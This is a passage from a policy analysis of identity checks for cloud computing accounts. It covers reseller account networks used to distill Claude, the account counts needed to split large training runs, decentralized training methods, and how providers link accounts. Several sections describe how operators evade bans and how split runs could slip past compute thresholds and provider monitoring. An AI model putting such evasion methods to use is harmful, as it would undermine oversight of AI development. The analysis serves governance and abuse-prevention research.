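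Anthropic accuses Chinese AI developers of using such accounts for distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The company says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts running at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

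Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives enough detail about four to work out how heavily they used each account.

| Company accused | Accounts | Requests to Claude | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
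| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on each account's use might have caught Alibaba, since few people send a chatbot 850 requests a day. It would not have caught Moonshot, because many honest customers send more than six a day. Anthropic could find a network like Moonshot's only by noticing what the accounts had in common. A cloud provider would have the same difficulty with any threshold based on each account's usage.

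The number of accounts also depends on whether one counts those used over a period or those in use on a single day. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, attributed more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June 2026. This is far more than the 3,500 or so accounts in use on the busiest day. The two figures may be compatible, because operators who keep losing accounts to bans will open many more over six weeks than they have running at once.

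The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Business Times published as *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how widespread the practice is.

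It is also unclear how many of these accounts were free. Anthropic describes fake and stolen cards, virtual cards and stolen access keys, which suggests that many accounts were at least set up to pay. It also says fraudsters most commonly exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups. So the evidence is stronger on how easily people open accounts under false identities than on free trials.

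### Short-lived servers used for attacks

The attackers that BIS had in mind have different motives from miners and resellers. Someone who rents a server for a few days to send phishing emails uses only a few dollars' worth of computing, but if the attack could bring in thousands of dollars, he can afford to spend far more on an account than a miner can. A check that would make mining unprofitable might therefore hardly deter him.

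There are examples of such servers but very few measurements. Anthropic describes a group apparently linked to Russian intelligence that kept malicious software on disposable servers. It also describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten AWS machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys developers had left in them. It doesn't say how long any of these servers lasted, how the attackers paid for them or whether they used trial accounts.

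Ten machines need at least ten virtual processors, twice the default quota for a new account in one region of AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. If AWS applies similar limits elsewhere, the criminal must have either had an account with a higher quota or spread the machines across several accounts or regions. This kind of attack is possible with small accounts, but there is no evidence that he used a free one.

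### Which harms depend on small accounts?

Some of this abuse costs the provider money, some hurts other people and some could increase the risks from AI. GitLab's list of abuse includes both mining, which mainly harms GitLab, and phishing pages, which harm anyone who enters a password. Small accounts are the main route for only some of these harms.

People who steal free computing mostly do it through free and trial accounts, because that is where providers give computing away. As long as the customer can't run up a bill, the loss from each account is modest, at $7 to $15 a month on the services Morin studied and no more than $300 for a trial at one of the large cloud providers. Morin warns that some of the loss may reach honest customers through higher prices or slower machines. But the provider loses money too, so it already has a reason to act, and it can reduce the free offer or ask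 for a payment card without any new law. Provider losses are therefore a fairly weak argument for compulsory identity checks.

Harm to third parties is a better argument for identity checks. A phishing email sent from a provider's machine mostly harms people other than the provider, so the provider may do too little to prevent it. Attackers can certainly use small accounts for this, since a phishing site doesn't need a GPU. But they can also use paid accounts or break into other people's, and there is no good evidence on which they use most.

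Sysdig, Unit 42, Okta and Anthropic don't report what share of cloud abuse comes from free or trial accounts, which would be the most useful figure. It can't be estimated from their cases either, because Sysdig and Unit 42 investigated one campaign, and Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. AWS, Google and Microsoft could calculate the share for their own services by recording the type of account behind each confirmed case of abuse.

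Policymakers would also need to know what share of free accounts are abusive. Suppose free accounts caused 80% of abuse but only one in a hundred was abusive. Checking all of them would cover most of the abuse, but the provider would check 99 honest customers for every abuser. If free accounts caused only 5% of abuse, the provider might check just as many honest customers to cover very little of the abuse.

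Small cloud accounts aren't the main route to training a powerful AI model today, because they have GPU limits and small credits. They would matter much more if someone could get GPUs on thousands of them and make the machines work together on one model. Anthropic's evidence suggests that networks of fraudulent accounts are a major route to copying an existing model, but many of those accounts are with the AI company itself, where a rule for IaaS providers would not apply.

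## Could a large training run be split across small accounts?

Anyone who wanted to train a large model on small accounts would have to split the job across many of them, so it helps to start by counting accounts. If a training run needs C FLOP in total and one account can supply F, the number of accounts is

n = C / F

F depends on how much computing the account's credit buys. At the earlier figures of $3 and about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, a $300 trial credit would buy about 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, if the provider let people spend it on GPUs. A $100,000 startup credit would buy about 33,000 H100-hours, or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

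| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost at $3 per H100-hour | $300 trial credits needed | $100,000 startup credits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $208,000 | 695 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | $21 million | 69,000 | 209 |
| 10²⁶ | $208 million | 694,000 | 2,084 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | $1.25 billion | 4.2 million | 12,500 |

The number of accounts needed rises with the hourly price of compute. At $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 579,000 trial credits, and two startup credits would cover a run of 10²³ FLOP.

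The first three sizes match thresholds in current law. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The last row is roughly the training compute of the largest models at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the largest training runs over the internet at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP and says models such as xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times more. Newer models have probably used even more.

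An organised fraudster could open 695 accounts without much trouble, since the PurpleUrchin miners opened more than 130,000. Even 694,000 might be possible. It would mean opening about five accounts a minute over the 90 days that Google's credit lasts, which is close to the miners' best rate at GitHub. But fraud on that scale would cost the provider $2.3 million a day, whereas the miners' GitHub and Heroku accounts used perhaps $1.3 million of computing in total. The provider would very probably notice.

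### Why the count is too low

The formula adds up computing time across accounts, so a hundred hours from each of a thousand accounts count as 100,000 hours of training. In practice, much of that computing time would be lost.

The biggest obstacle is that most trial accounts can't use GPUs. Suppose each account had only the five ordinary virtual processors of AWS's European default quota, and each processor performed 10¹¹ useful operations a second, which is a generous estimate. An account running all five for 90 days would supply about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than an H100 supplies in three hours. A run of 10²³ FLOP would need about 26,000 accounts instead of 695, and a run of 10²⁶ would need 26 million.

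Trial credits also expire, after a month at Microsoft and three months at Google. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s running continuously. Each trial credit would pay for about four days on one chip, so across the whole network an account would run out of credit about every 11 seconds.

Most developers also need computing for experiments and revisions, beyond the final training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that these can bring the total to two to four times the amount used in the run itself. Someone copying a published recipe could probably avoid some of that extra computing.

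Even with enough GPUs, the machines have to work together. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and share the update, several times a second. In a data centre, special cables carry this traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of these connections at tens of gigabytes a second. Ordinary internet links carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less.

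Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in the usual way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send. Rented machines usually have faster connections than homes, but at a gigabit a second training would still take about 300 years. For a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that ordinary synchronised training over slow links kept the chips busy only 1% of the time.

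Memory is another problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes, and training it needs several times that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a thousand accounts with one GPU each would have to hold separate pieces of the model and constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

Ordinary training also stops when one machine drops out, because every chip waits for all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time, but a network that lost an account every 11 seconds would be interrupted again before it could restart.

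### What training over the internet has achieved

Researchers have found ways around much of this, mainly because they want to pool computers that different people own. In some methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine a compressed record of their changes. Epoch AI reports that a site can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Other methods give each site a different slice of the model, so machines with less memory can take part.

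The best-documented large run produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections on 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for this run. At the prices assumed here, that much H100 time would cost a million dollars, the value of about 3,300 trial credits or 10 startup credits.

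| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Machines taking part | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 from contributors over the whole run, plus the organiser's own | 63% as much training per unit of computing power as in a data centre |

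Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. So the method produces a respectable model, a few years behind the best. Its training compute exceeded the European guideline of 10²³ FLOP, but was about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and a two-hundredth of California's 10²⁶.

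Covenant's participants were unlike people with trial accounts, though. Each had to supply at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, so each site could hold a whole copy of the model. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in a typical round. They cooperated openly, in return for rewards recorded on a blockchain. Someone splitting a run to avoid notice would have to get similar machines from providers who didn't know what the other machines were for.

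Pluralis-8B is closer to the case of many small machines. Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, ran it for 40 days with 330 contributors, who mostly used consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues, who work there, counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and the model still learned almost as well as one trained in a data centre. But the contributors may have supplied little of the computing. In one snapshot of the run, Pluralis' own dashboard showed the company's machines providing 92% of the computing power and contributors providing 8%, though the shares may have been different at other times.

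0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025 over gigabit-per-second links. Its press release omits the amount of training data, so readers can't calculate the FLOP, and the company was disputing a competitor's record when it made the claim. It also announced that it would train the model again in public.

The efficiency figures in the table leave out part of the loss. Covenant's sites wasted little time, training for 20 minutes and then spending about 70 seconds exchanging results. But when sites work separately for 20 minutes, each operation may teach the model less than it would in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing for the same result. Extending that trend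 to 32,000 sites gives a factor of about 7.5, which would raise the number of trial accounts needed from 694,000 to more than five million. Nobody has tested anything near that scale, so the real factor could be very different.

The newer methods make a run harder to interrupt. In small-scale tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining results, and that it recovered once the system dropped the failing ones. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips carry on when another group fails. Dividing 2.4 million simulated chips into eight groups raised the share of useful work to 80%, from 40% in a single flexible system. A provider that closed a few accounts might slow a split run without stopping it. But these tests simulated machines that broke at random and later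 came back, whereas a provider that found the connection between the accounts could close them all on the same day.

Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about five-fold for the largest models overall. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, because the organisers would struggle to find enough computers. A network matching the peak power of Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

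The people who worry most about distributed training usually have in mind pieces much larger than a small account could run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Large companies may well split runs this way to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites because no single site could easily supply that much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, reports that Google's method has trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions without losing quality. Twenty large customers would be far easier to coordinate than half a million free accounts, and a check on trial customers would not affect those large customers.

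### Fine-tuning and running a model

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model starts from random weights and learns from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, takes much less computing. Many capable models have open weights that anyone can download, so a person with a small account can fine-tune one of those.

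After pretraining Covenant-72B, its developers fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens to follow instructions. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute used for pretraining. At $3 an H100-hour, it would cost about $13,000. That would take 45 trial credits, and one startup credit would pay for seven such runs.

Many fine-tuning jobs are smaller still. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 29 H100-hours, which costs less than $90. The account would need several GPUs at once to have enough memory, but only for a few hours. A person may not need a cloud account at all. *LLMQ* (2026) describes software that can fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on one mid-range gaming card, and one with 32 billion on a workstation with four high-end cards.

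Running a finished model is the easiest job to divide, because each copy can answer a different request without exchanging data with the others. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so $300 of H100 time could in theory produce a billion tokens from a model with 70 billion weights. The real number would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the chip spends much of its time moving data from memory. A model too big for any one customer's machine can still run on scattered hardware. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers run Llama 3.1 405B together by each loading a part of it. The project reports up to six tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight model, which is slow but enough for a chatbot.

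Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models, falls between these cases. The model attempts many problems, and developers adjust its weights according to how well it did. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* says that producing the attempts often takes more than 90% of the run's time. That part is ordinary use of a model, so many separate machines can do it while a data-centre GPU updates the weights. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect, another company that works on internet training, used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-weight model this way. A group with many small GPU accounts would probably do better to improve an existing open model than to pretrain a new one.

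*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models that can be trained below the threshold aren't dangerous. If a dangerous open model already exists, a few GPU accounts may be enough to adapt or run it. No one would have to split up a large training run, and a rule that looks only at such runs would miss this activity. Egan and Heim accept this limit. They note that some small models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but argue that a threshold low enough to cover every such model would mean collecting too much information to be useful and burdening too many customers.

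### How one provider can link accounts

Accounts are linked when a provider has grounds to treat them as controlled by the same party. The provider can then apply its quotas and thresholds to their combined use, so splitting a training run across them no longer helps. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for finding one party that acts as several customers, and think providers probably do this already to enforce their terms. Providers have a reason to, because they limit each customer to one free trial.

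Providers can look for links between accounts in the details collected at sign-up, such as cards, phone numbers and internet addresses. People who open accounts in bulk often reuse some of these details. Okta, for example, traced more than 105,000 sign-up attempts to 251 internet addresses. Accounts controlled by the same customer may also open at about the same time, run the same software on the same kind of machine, or start and stop together.

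A provider also needs to know how much computing the accounts are doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that it already has billing information and basic data on how customers use its hardware. They think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and to tell whether it is a large training run, without reading the customer's code or data. If 50 accounts each use 100 H100-hours, the provider can add these up to 5,000 hours once it knows the accounts belong together.

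The machines in a split training run must also keep exchanging results about the same model, a weakness that mining doesn't share to the same extent. Covenant's sites uploaded their results to shared storage after every round, roughly every 21 minutes. A provider that saw hundreds of apparently unrelated GPU accounts sending data to the same place on the same schedule would have good reason to investigate, and it could see this pattern even if the customers had encrypted the data. Egan and Heim suggest research into whether such traffic could help distinguish training from running a model.

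None of these signals proves that one person controls the accounts. Thirty students on a university course might sign up in the same hour from the same network and run the same exercise, and their accounts would look much like a fraudster's. If the provider only adds up their usage, the students will rarely notice, because coursework uses so little. If it closes linked accounts automatically, the whole class could lose access. It is unclear how often either happens, because large providers don't publish how many accounts they link or how many of those links are wrong.

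Providers can also link accounts more easily when there are more of them to compare. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs 695 trial accounts, each of which could reveal a reused card or a suspicious login. With startup credits, the same run needs only three accounts, and if they belong to three companies with different founders and cards, the provider may find nothing that connects them.

### Splitting across several providers

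Those three accounts could be with three different providers, so each provider would see only one account's usage. Over 90 days, each account would use about 11 H100s on average, which is unremarkable for an AI startup and far below the November export rule's threshold of about 750 H100s.

Egan and Heim expected providers to recognize the customers behind the biggest runs by the size of their orders. A customer who wants thousands of GPUs usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order before the work starts. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall either far below a frontier threshold or well above it, with few in between. A large customer could look like several smaller ones by splitting the work across providers, much as people break up bank deposits to avoid reporting.

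*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this danger and cites earlier research that calls detection without information sharing between providers "challenging". It also quotes a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's objection seems too pessimistic about small accounts today, because they are hard to use together, but it is stronger where a few large accounts would be enough.

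Training runs that span several providers already happen publicly. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says the company's runs combine GPUs in people's homes with machines from major cloud providers and small operators on GPU marketplaces. Each cloud provider would see a customer renting a GPU and exchanging data with addresses outside its network, as many ordinary services do. The provider might guess that the machine was helping to train something, but it couldn't tell how large the whole run was.

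Governments could look for the traffic between providers instead. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet service providers to watch for suspicious data transfers, though it concedes that competent adversaries might evade this. It also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or using intelligence agencies to find hidden runs. These measures are meant for models that could cause a catastrophe, and would be disproportionate for someone collecting free trials.

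A more modest option is for cloud providers to share information about their customers with each other. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this, so they ask the government for guidance or, if necessary, legal protection. US antitrust authorities have set a helpful precedent by saying that properly designed schemes for sharing information about cyber threats are unlikely to cause problems. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

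The lists have to contain something that stays the same across providers. If a customer gives AWS, Google and Microsoft different names, email addresses and cards, comparing the lists will find no match, however well the companies cooperate.

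## Would identity checks stop the abuse?

If a customer had to show the same passport to AWS, Google and Microsoft, the companies could match it across those lists and work out that one person held all three accounts, even if he had given each company a different email address and card. They would miss him if he showed each one a different false passport.

Checks could reduce abuse partly by making accounts more expensive. A fraudster who needs a document and a matching face for each account has to buy, borrow or forge them, which costs money even if nobody identifies him. Checks could also make bans harder to get around. The reseller that replaced each account Anthropic banned would have needed a steady supply of identity documents if each ban had also made a document unusable.

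The remaining benefits, attribution and deterrence, depend on the provider having the right name. Attribution means working out who was responsible for an attack, and investigators could ask the provider who rented the server it came from. Attribution doesn't always deter attackers, because some don't expect to be caught and punished. An American student who has shown AWS his own driving licence has good reason not to send phishing emails from his account. A Russian intelligence officer would use someone else's licence, and probably wouldn't expect to stand trial even if investigators found his name.

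### The case against

*Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concludes that making cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American servers and networks. The White House requested the study in December 2022 from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members are executives from technology, telecoms and defence companies.

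The attackers who most worry investigators are also the best at evading identity checks. A state-backed group can rent a server using an American internet address, phone number and street address. It can also break into a server that someone else rents, so the provider's records show the victim's identity.

NSTAC also heard that criminals would adapt. Sellers of false identities would get more business, and some attackers would move to foreign providers that don't cooperate with US investigators. NSTAC notes that the FBI may prefer attackers to stay on American machines, where it can monitor and disrupt them, while the National Security Agency may prefer them abroad, where it can use its intelligence-gathering powers.

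Some of the objections apply only to the kind of KYC that NSTAC examined. NSTAC says checks aimed at foreigners would encourage attackers to pose as Americans. This is probably right, but checking everyone would remove that incentive. NSTAC also points out that attackers often buy through foreign resellers, which the rule might not reach. The 2024 draft tried to cover those resellers, but it relied on the order that President Trump later revoked.

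NSTAC says nobody showed it a rigorous study of the policy options, and it couldn't establish how common the abuse was. One government official who briefed it had no data on whether identity checks would be useful. Other officials thought KYC would improve threat monitoring, but NSTAC doesn't report any figures from them. Its finding is therefore a judgement by people who know the industry, some of whom had a stake in the answer. According to NSTAC's minutes, *Member Conference Call* (2023), executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the study, a Microsoft executive chaired the committee, and the members approved the report unanimously. Amazon and Microsoft would have to pay for the checks, but they also see more cloud fraud than almost anyone else.

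Hock Tan of Broadcom, who presented the finding at that meeting, said more cautiously that KYC requirements *alone* were not likely to reduce abuse. His version is easier to defend than the written one, and it leaves open whether checks would help when providers combine them with other measures.

Two business groups made similar arguments to BIS in 2024. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says a CIP depends on malicious people telling the truth about who and where they are. That overstates the problem, because verification is meant to spare the provider from taking the customer's word for it. His claim that criminals find it easy to falsify identities is more plausible, but he gives no figures for how often they get past a document check. His letter also relies heavily on NSTAC's report, so it adds little evidence. SIIA, a software trade association, also doubts that a CIP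 would deter malicious actors and expects some to evade it.

As a fallback, Voci suggests checking only customers from "countries of concern". This would spare many honest foreigners, but by his own argument, attackers could easily avoid the checks if they claimed to come from somewhere else.

### Watching what accounts do

Voci and SIIA want to replace the CIP with a security programme that is already in BIS's draft, where it could exempt a provider from the identity checks. BIS calls it an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Voci also asks for clearer standards, a right of appeal, and no duty to build a CIP while a provider waits for a decision.

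Many providers already take the kind of steps that such a programme would include, and NSTAC describes them. A provider can block automated sign-ups and look for details that don't match, such as a German address and an internet connection in Brazil. Some providers train a machine-learning model on old accounts labelled as abusive or not, and use it to reject applicants or give them a trust score. Low starting quotas, like those at AWS, are another such step.

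Once an account is open, the provider can block the port that servers normally use to send email, which prevents a lot of spam. It can also limit outgoing traffic so that its machines can't help flood a website, look for odd patterns in billing and usage, follow up complaints from outsiders and suspend suspicious accounts.

The other part of the programme is information sharing, because no single company sees a whole attack. The company that rented out the server sees the bill and the logins, while the one that sold the attacker a web address may have different contact details for him. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* notes that the 2024 proposal invites a "consortium" approach among providers. NSTAC thinks companies could make abuse significantly more expensive by working together to identify fraudulent accounts.

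An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop an attacker from taking over an account whose honest owner has already passed it, but monitoring can catch the attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a thriving criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, often accounts that their owners have stopped using.

But the evidence that monitoring works is no better than the evidence that identity checks do. NSTAC admits that sophisticated states and criminals still get past the best of these measures, the same complaint it makes about KYC. GitHub and Heroku were presumably watching for abuse when the PurpleUrchin miners signed up. Small providers often can't afford good monitoring tools. Monitoring also produces false alarms, and NSTAC warns that cutting off an innocent customer could cause serious harm.

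The two approaches also overlap. A provider that compares a customer's name, address and phone number is doing a weak identity check, even if it never asks for a document. NSTAC says the existing measures help by raising attackers' costs. If that justifies monitoring, it also justifies identity checks that raise costs enough to matter.

### A worked example

State-backed hackers may be willing to pay almost anything for an account, but people who abuse free accounts for money need to earn more from an account than it costs them. A check that added $1 to the cost of each account would have cost the PurpleUrchin miners $130,000, but the free allowances on most of their accounts would have earned them less than $2,000.

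Suppose that an account yields $50, perhaps from resold credit, and costs $1 to obtain. The provider closes some accounts before they earn anything. If *s* is the share that last long enough to earn the $50, and *c* is the cost of obtaining an account, the average profit per account is

profit = $50 × s − c

so the fraudster breaks even when s = c / $50. The table shows what happens if an identity check raises the cost to $20 or $80.

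| Cost of one account | Profit if every account survives | Share that must survive to break even | Average profit if 30% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $49 | 2% | $14 |
| $20 | $30 | 40% | −$5 |
| $80 | −$30 | Cannot break even | −$65 |

If each account costs the fraudster $1, he still makes money when the provider closes 97 of every 100 accounts before they earn anything. If each costs $80, he loses money even if the provider never closes any. An identity check that raises the cost to $20 still leaves him a profit of $30 per account, and monitoring that catches 70% of accounts, without the check, leaves him $14. With both, he loses $5 per account, so I think it's a mistake to treat identity checks and monitoring as alternatives.

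The $20 and $80 are assumptions, and real accounts don't all yield $50. Poison Claude, the service that resells AWS credit, would take in $10 to $30 from an account that earned both of AWS's $100 credits, so a $20 check might or might not put it out of business. A phisher would readily pay $80, and a large company might too. At that price, the roughly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, which were used to query a model rather than rent machines, would have cost about $2 million, far less than it costs to develop a leading AI model.

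An identity check could stop a careless abuser even if he stood to gain a lot. If he hasn't planned ahead, he may have no false document to hand, so he would have to use his own or give up.

The cost per account also depends on how often the fraudster can use the same identity. If a stolen identity costs $80 and he opens one account with it at each of four providers, he pays $20 per account. If the providers don't compare records and the four accounts bring in $200, he makes $120. A check at a single provider may therefore cost him less than the full price of an identity.

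### What fake accounts have cost

Researchers have measured the price of phone-verified accounts. These prices can show whether sign-up checks affect the price of an account at all, but not how much a document check would add to it.

Accounts without phone verification used to be cheap. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts. According to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, the sellers typically charged $40 per thousand accounts. In the months they were active, they registered 10% to 20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged as spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

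Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, report that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. They also list Yahoo email accounts at $8 per thousand, so even if phone verification raised that price a hundredfold, an account would cost only 80 cents.

Sellers then found cheaper ways to pass the check. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, by the same team, reports that sellers used free internet phone services and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, and that the price of Google accounts fell by 30% to 40% until Google penalised some of these verifications. A similar fall would cut the cost of the $80 check in the example to between $48 and $56, about what the account yields. A provider can't assume that a check will stay expensive to pass.

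The most recent figures come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to pass a text-message check on more than 500 services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Service | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
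| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists AWS among the services for which sellers offer verifications. The Amazon price in the table may not be the price for AWS, but either way a fraudster would probably pay well under a dollar for a verification with a US number. Phone checks alone would hardly deter someone who makes $50 from an account.

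Each price covers one attempt, which may fail. When the researchers tried to open fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller's numbers and more than 90% with another's. If a buyer had to pay for failures too, each account opened with the worse seller's numbers would cost nearly five times the listed price. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because many services now block the virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk.

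A service's own vetting may also matter. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number for WhatsApp costs about $3, against 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, suggests WhatsApp may vet users more strictly, and WhatsApp says it screens them with "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers. This gives some support to the abuse deterrence programme, since the price differs about 37-fold with no identity document involved. But high demand for WhatsApp accounts could explain part of the gap.

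### SIM cards and photo ID

Rules requiring ID to buy a SIM card are the nearest comparison with compulsory checks for cloud accounts. A fake account verified with a Japanese phone number costs about 19 times as much as one verified with a US number, and one verified with an Australian number costs about 12 times as much. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The published averages don't separate the two effects, so the ID rules may account for only part of the difference.

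Where phone numbers are expensive in one country, fraudsters can often use cheaper ones from another. Roozenbeek notes that someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about American elections. A foreign number is less useful on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see it, and the price of numbers for those apps rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively in the month before national elections. But strict rules in Japan do little to protect a cloud provider that accepts British numbers, which cost ten cents each. The provider could fix this by applying the same document check to customers everywhere, but its competitors might not do the same.

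Russia's recent ban on registering accounts for other people shows the same limit. By September 2025, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers, but those based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the UK outlawed SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that sellers use to pass these checks. The Cambridge team says its index could track the UK law's effect once it is in force.

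None of this shows that SIM registration reduces crime. The Cambridge researchers think high prices probably suppress malicious activity, which is reasonable, but they measured prices and stocks of fake accounts, not fraud or its victims. If prices rise, criminals might buy fewer accounts and use each one more heavily, or steal existing accounts. The market itself is also poorly understood. Nobody had studied it systematically before, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper that introduced these results.

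### What providers could measure

Hosting companies could provide much better evidence about cloud accounts than the general claims Flow Swiss and GitLab have made for their checks. A provider could compare how many accounts it closed for abuse per thousand sign-ups, and how many complaints outsiders made about its machines, before and after it introduced a document check. It would also need to count hijacked accounts, in case attackers had switched to those.

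The price of a document-verified cloud account would help too, because it would show whether a check costs a fraudster $5 or $80. For attribution, it would be useful to know how often the name on an account led investigators to the attacker and how often it led to someone whose identity the attacker had stolen. NSTAC, Voci and SIIA don't give either number.

AWS is well placed to run part of this test now, while some new customers still go through its older sign-up, which ordinarily required a card. It could compare them with otherwise similar customers who use the quicker sign-up to find out how much abuse the card requirement had been preventing. The comparison would not show how much more abuse a passport check would prevent.

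## What would checks cost small developers and small providers?

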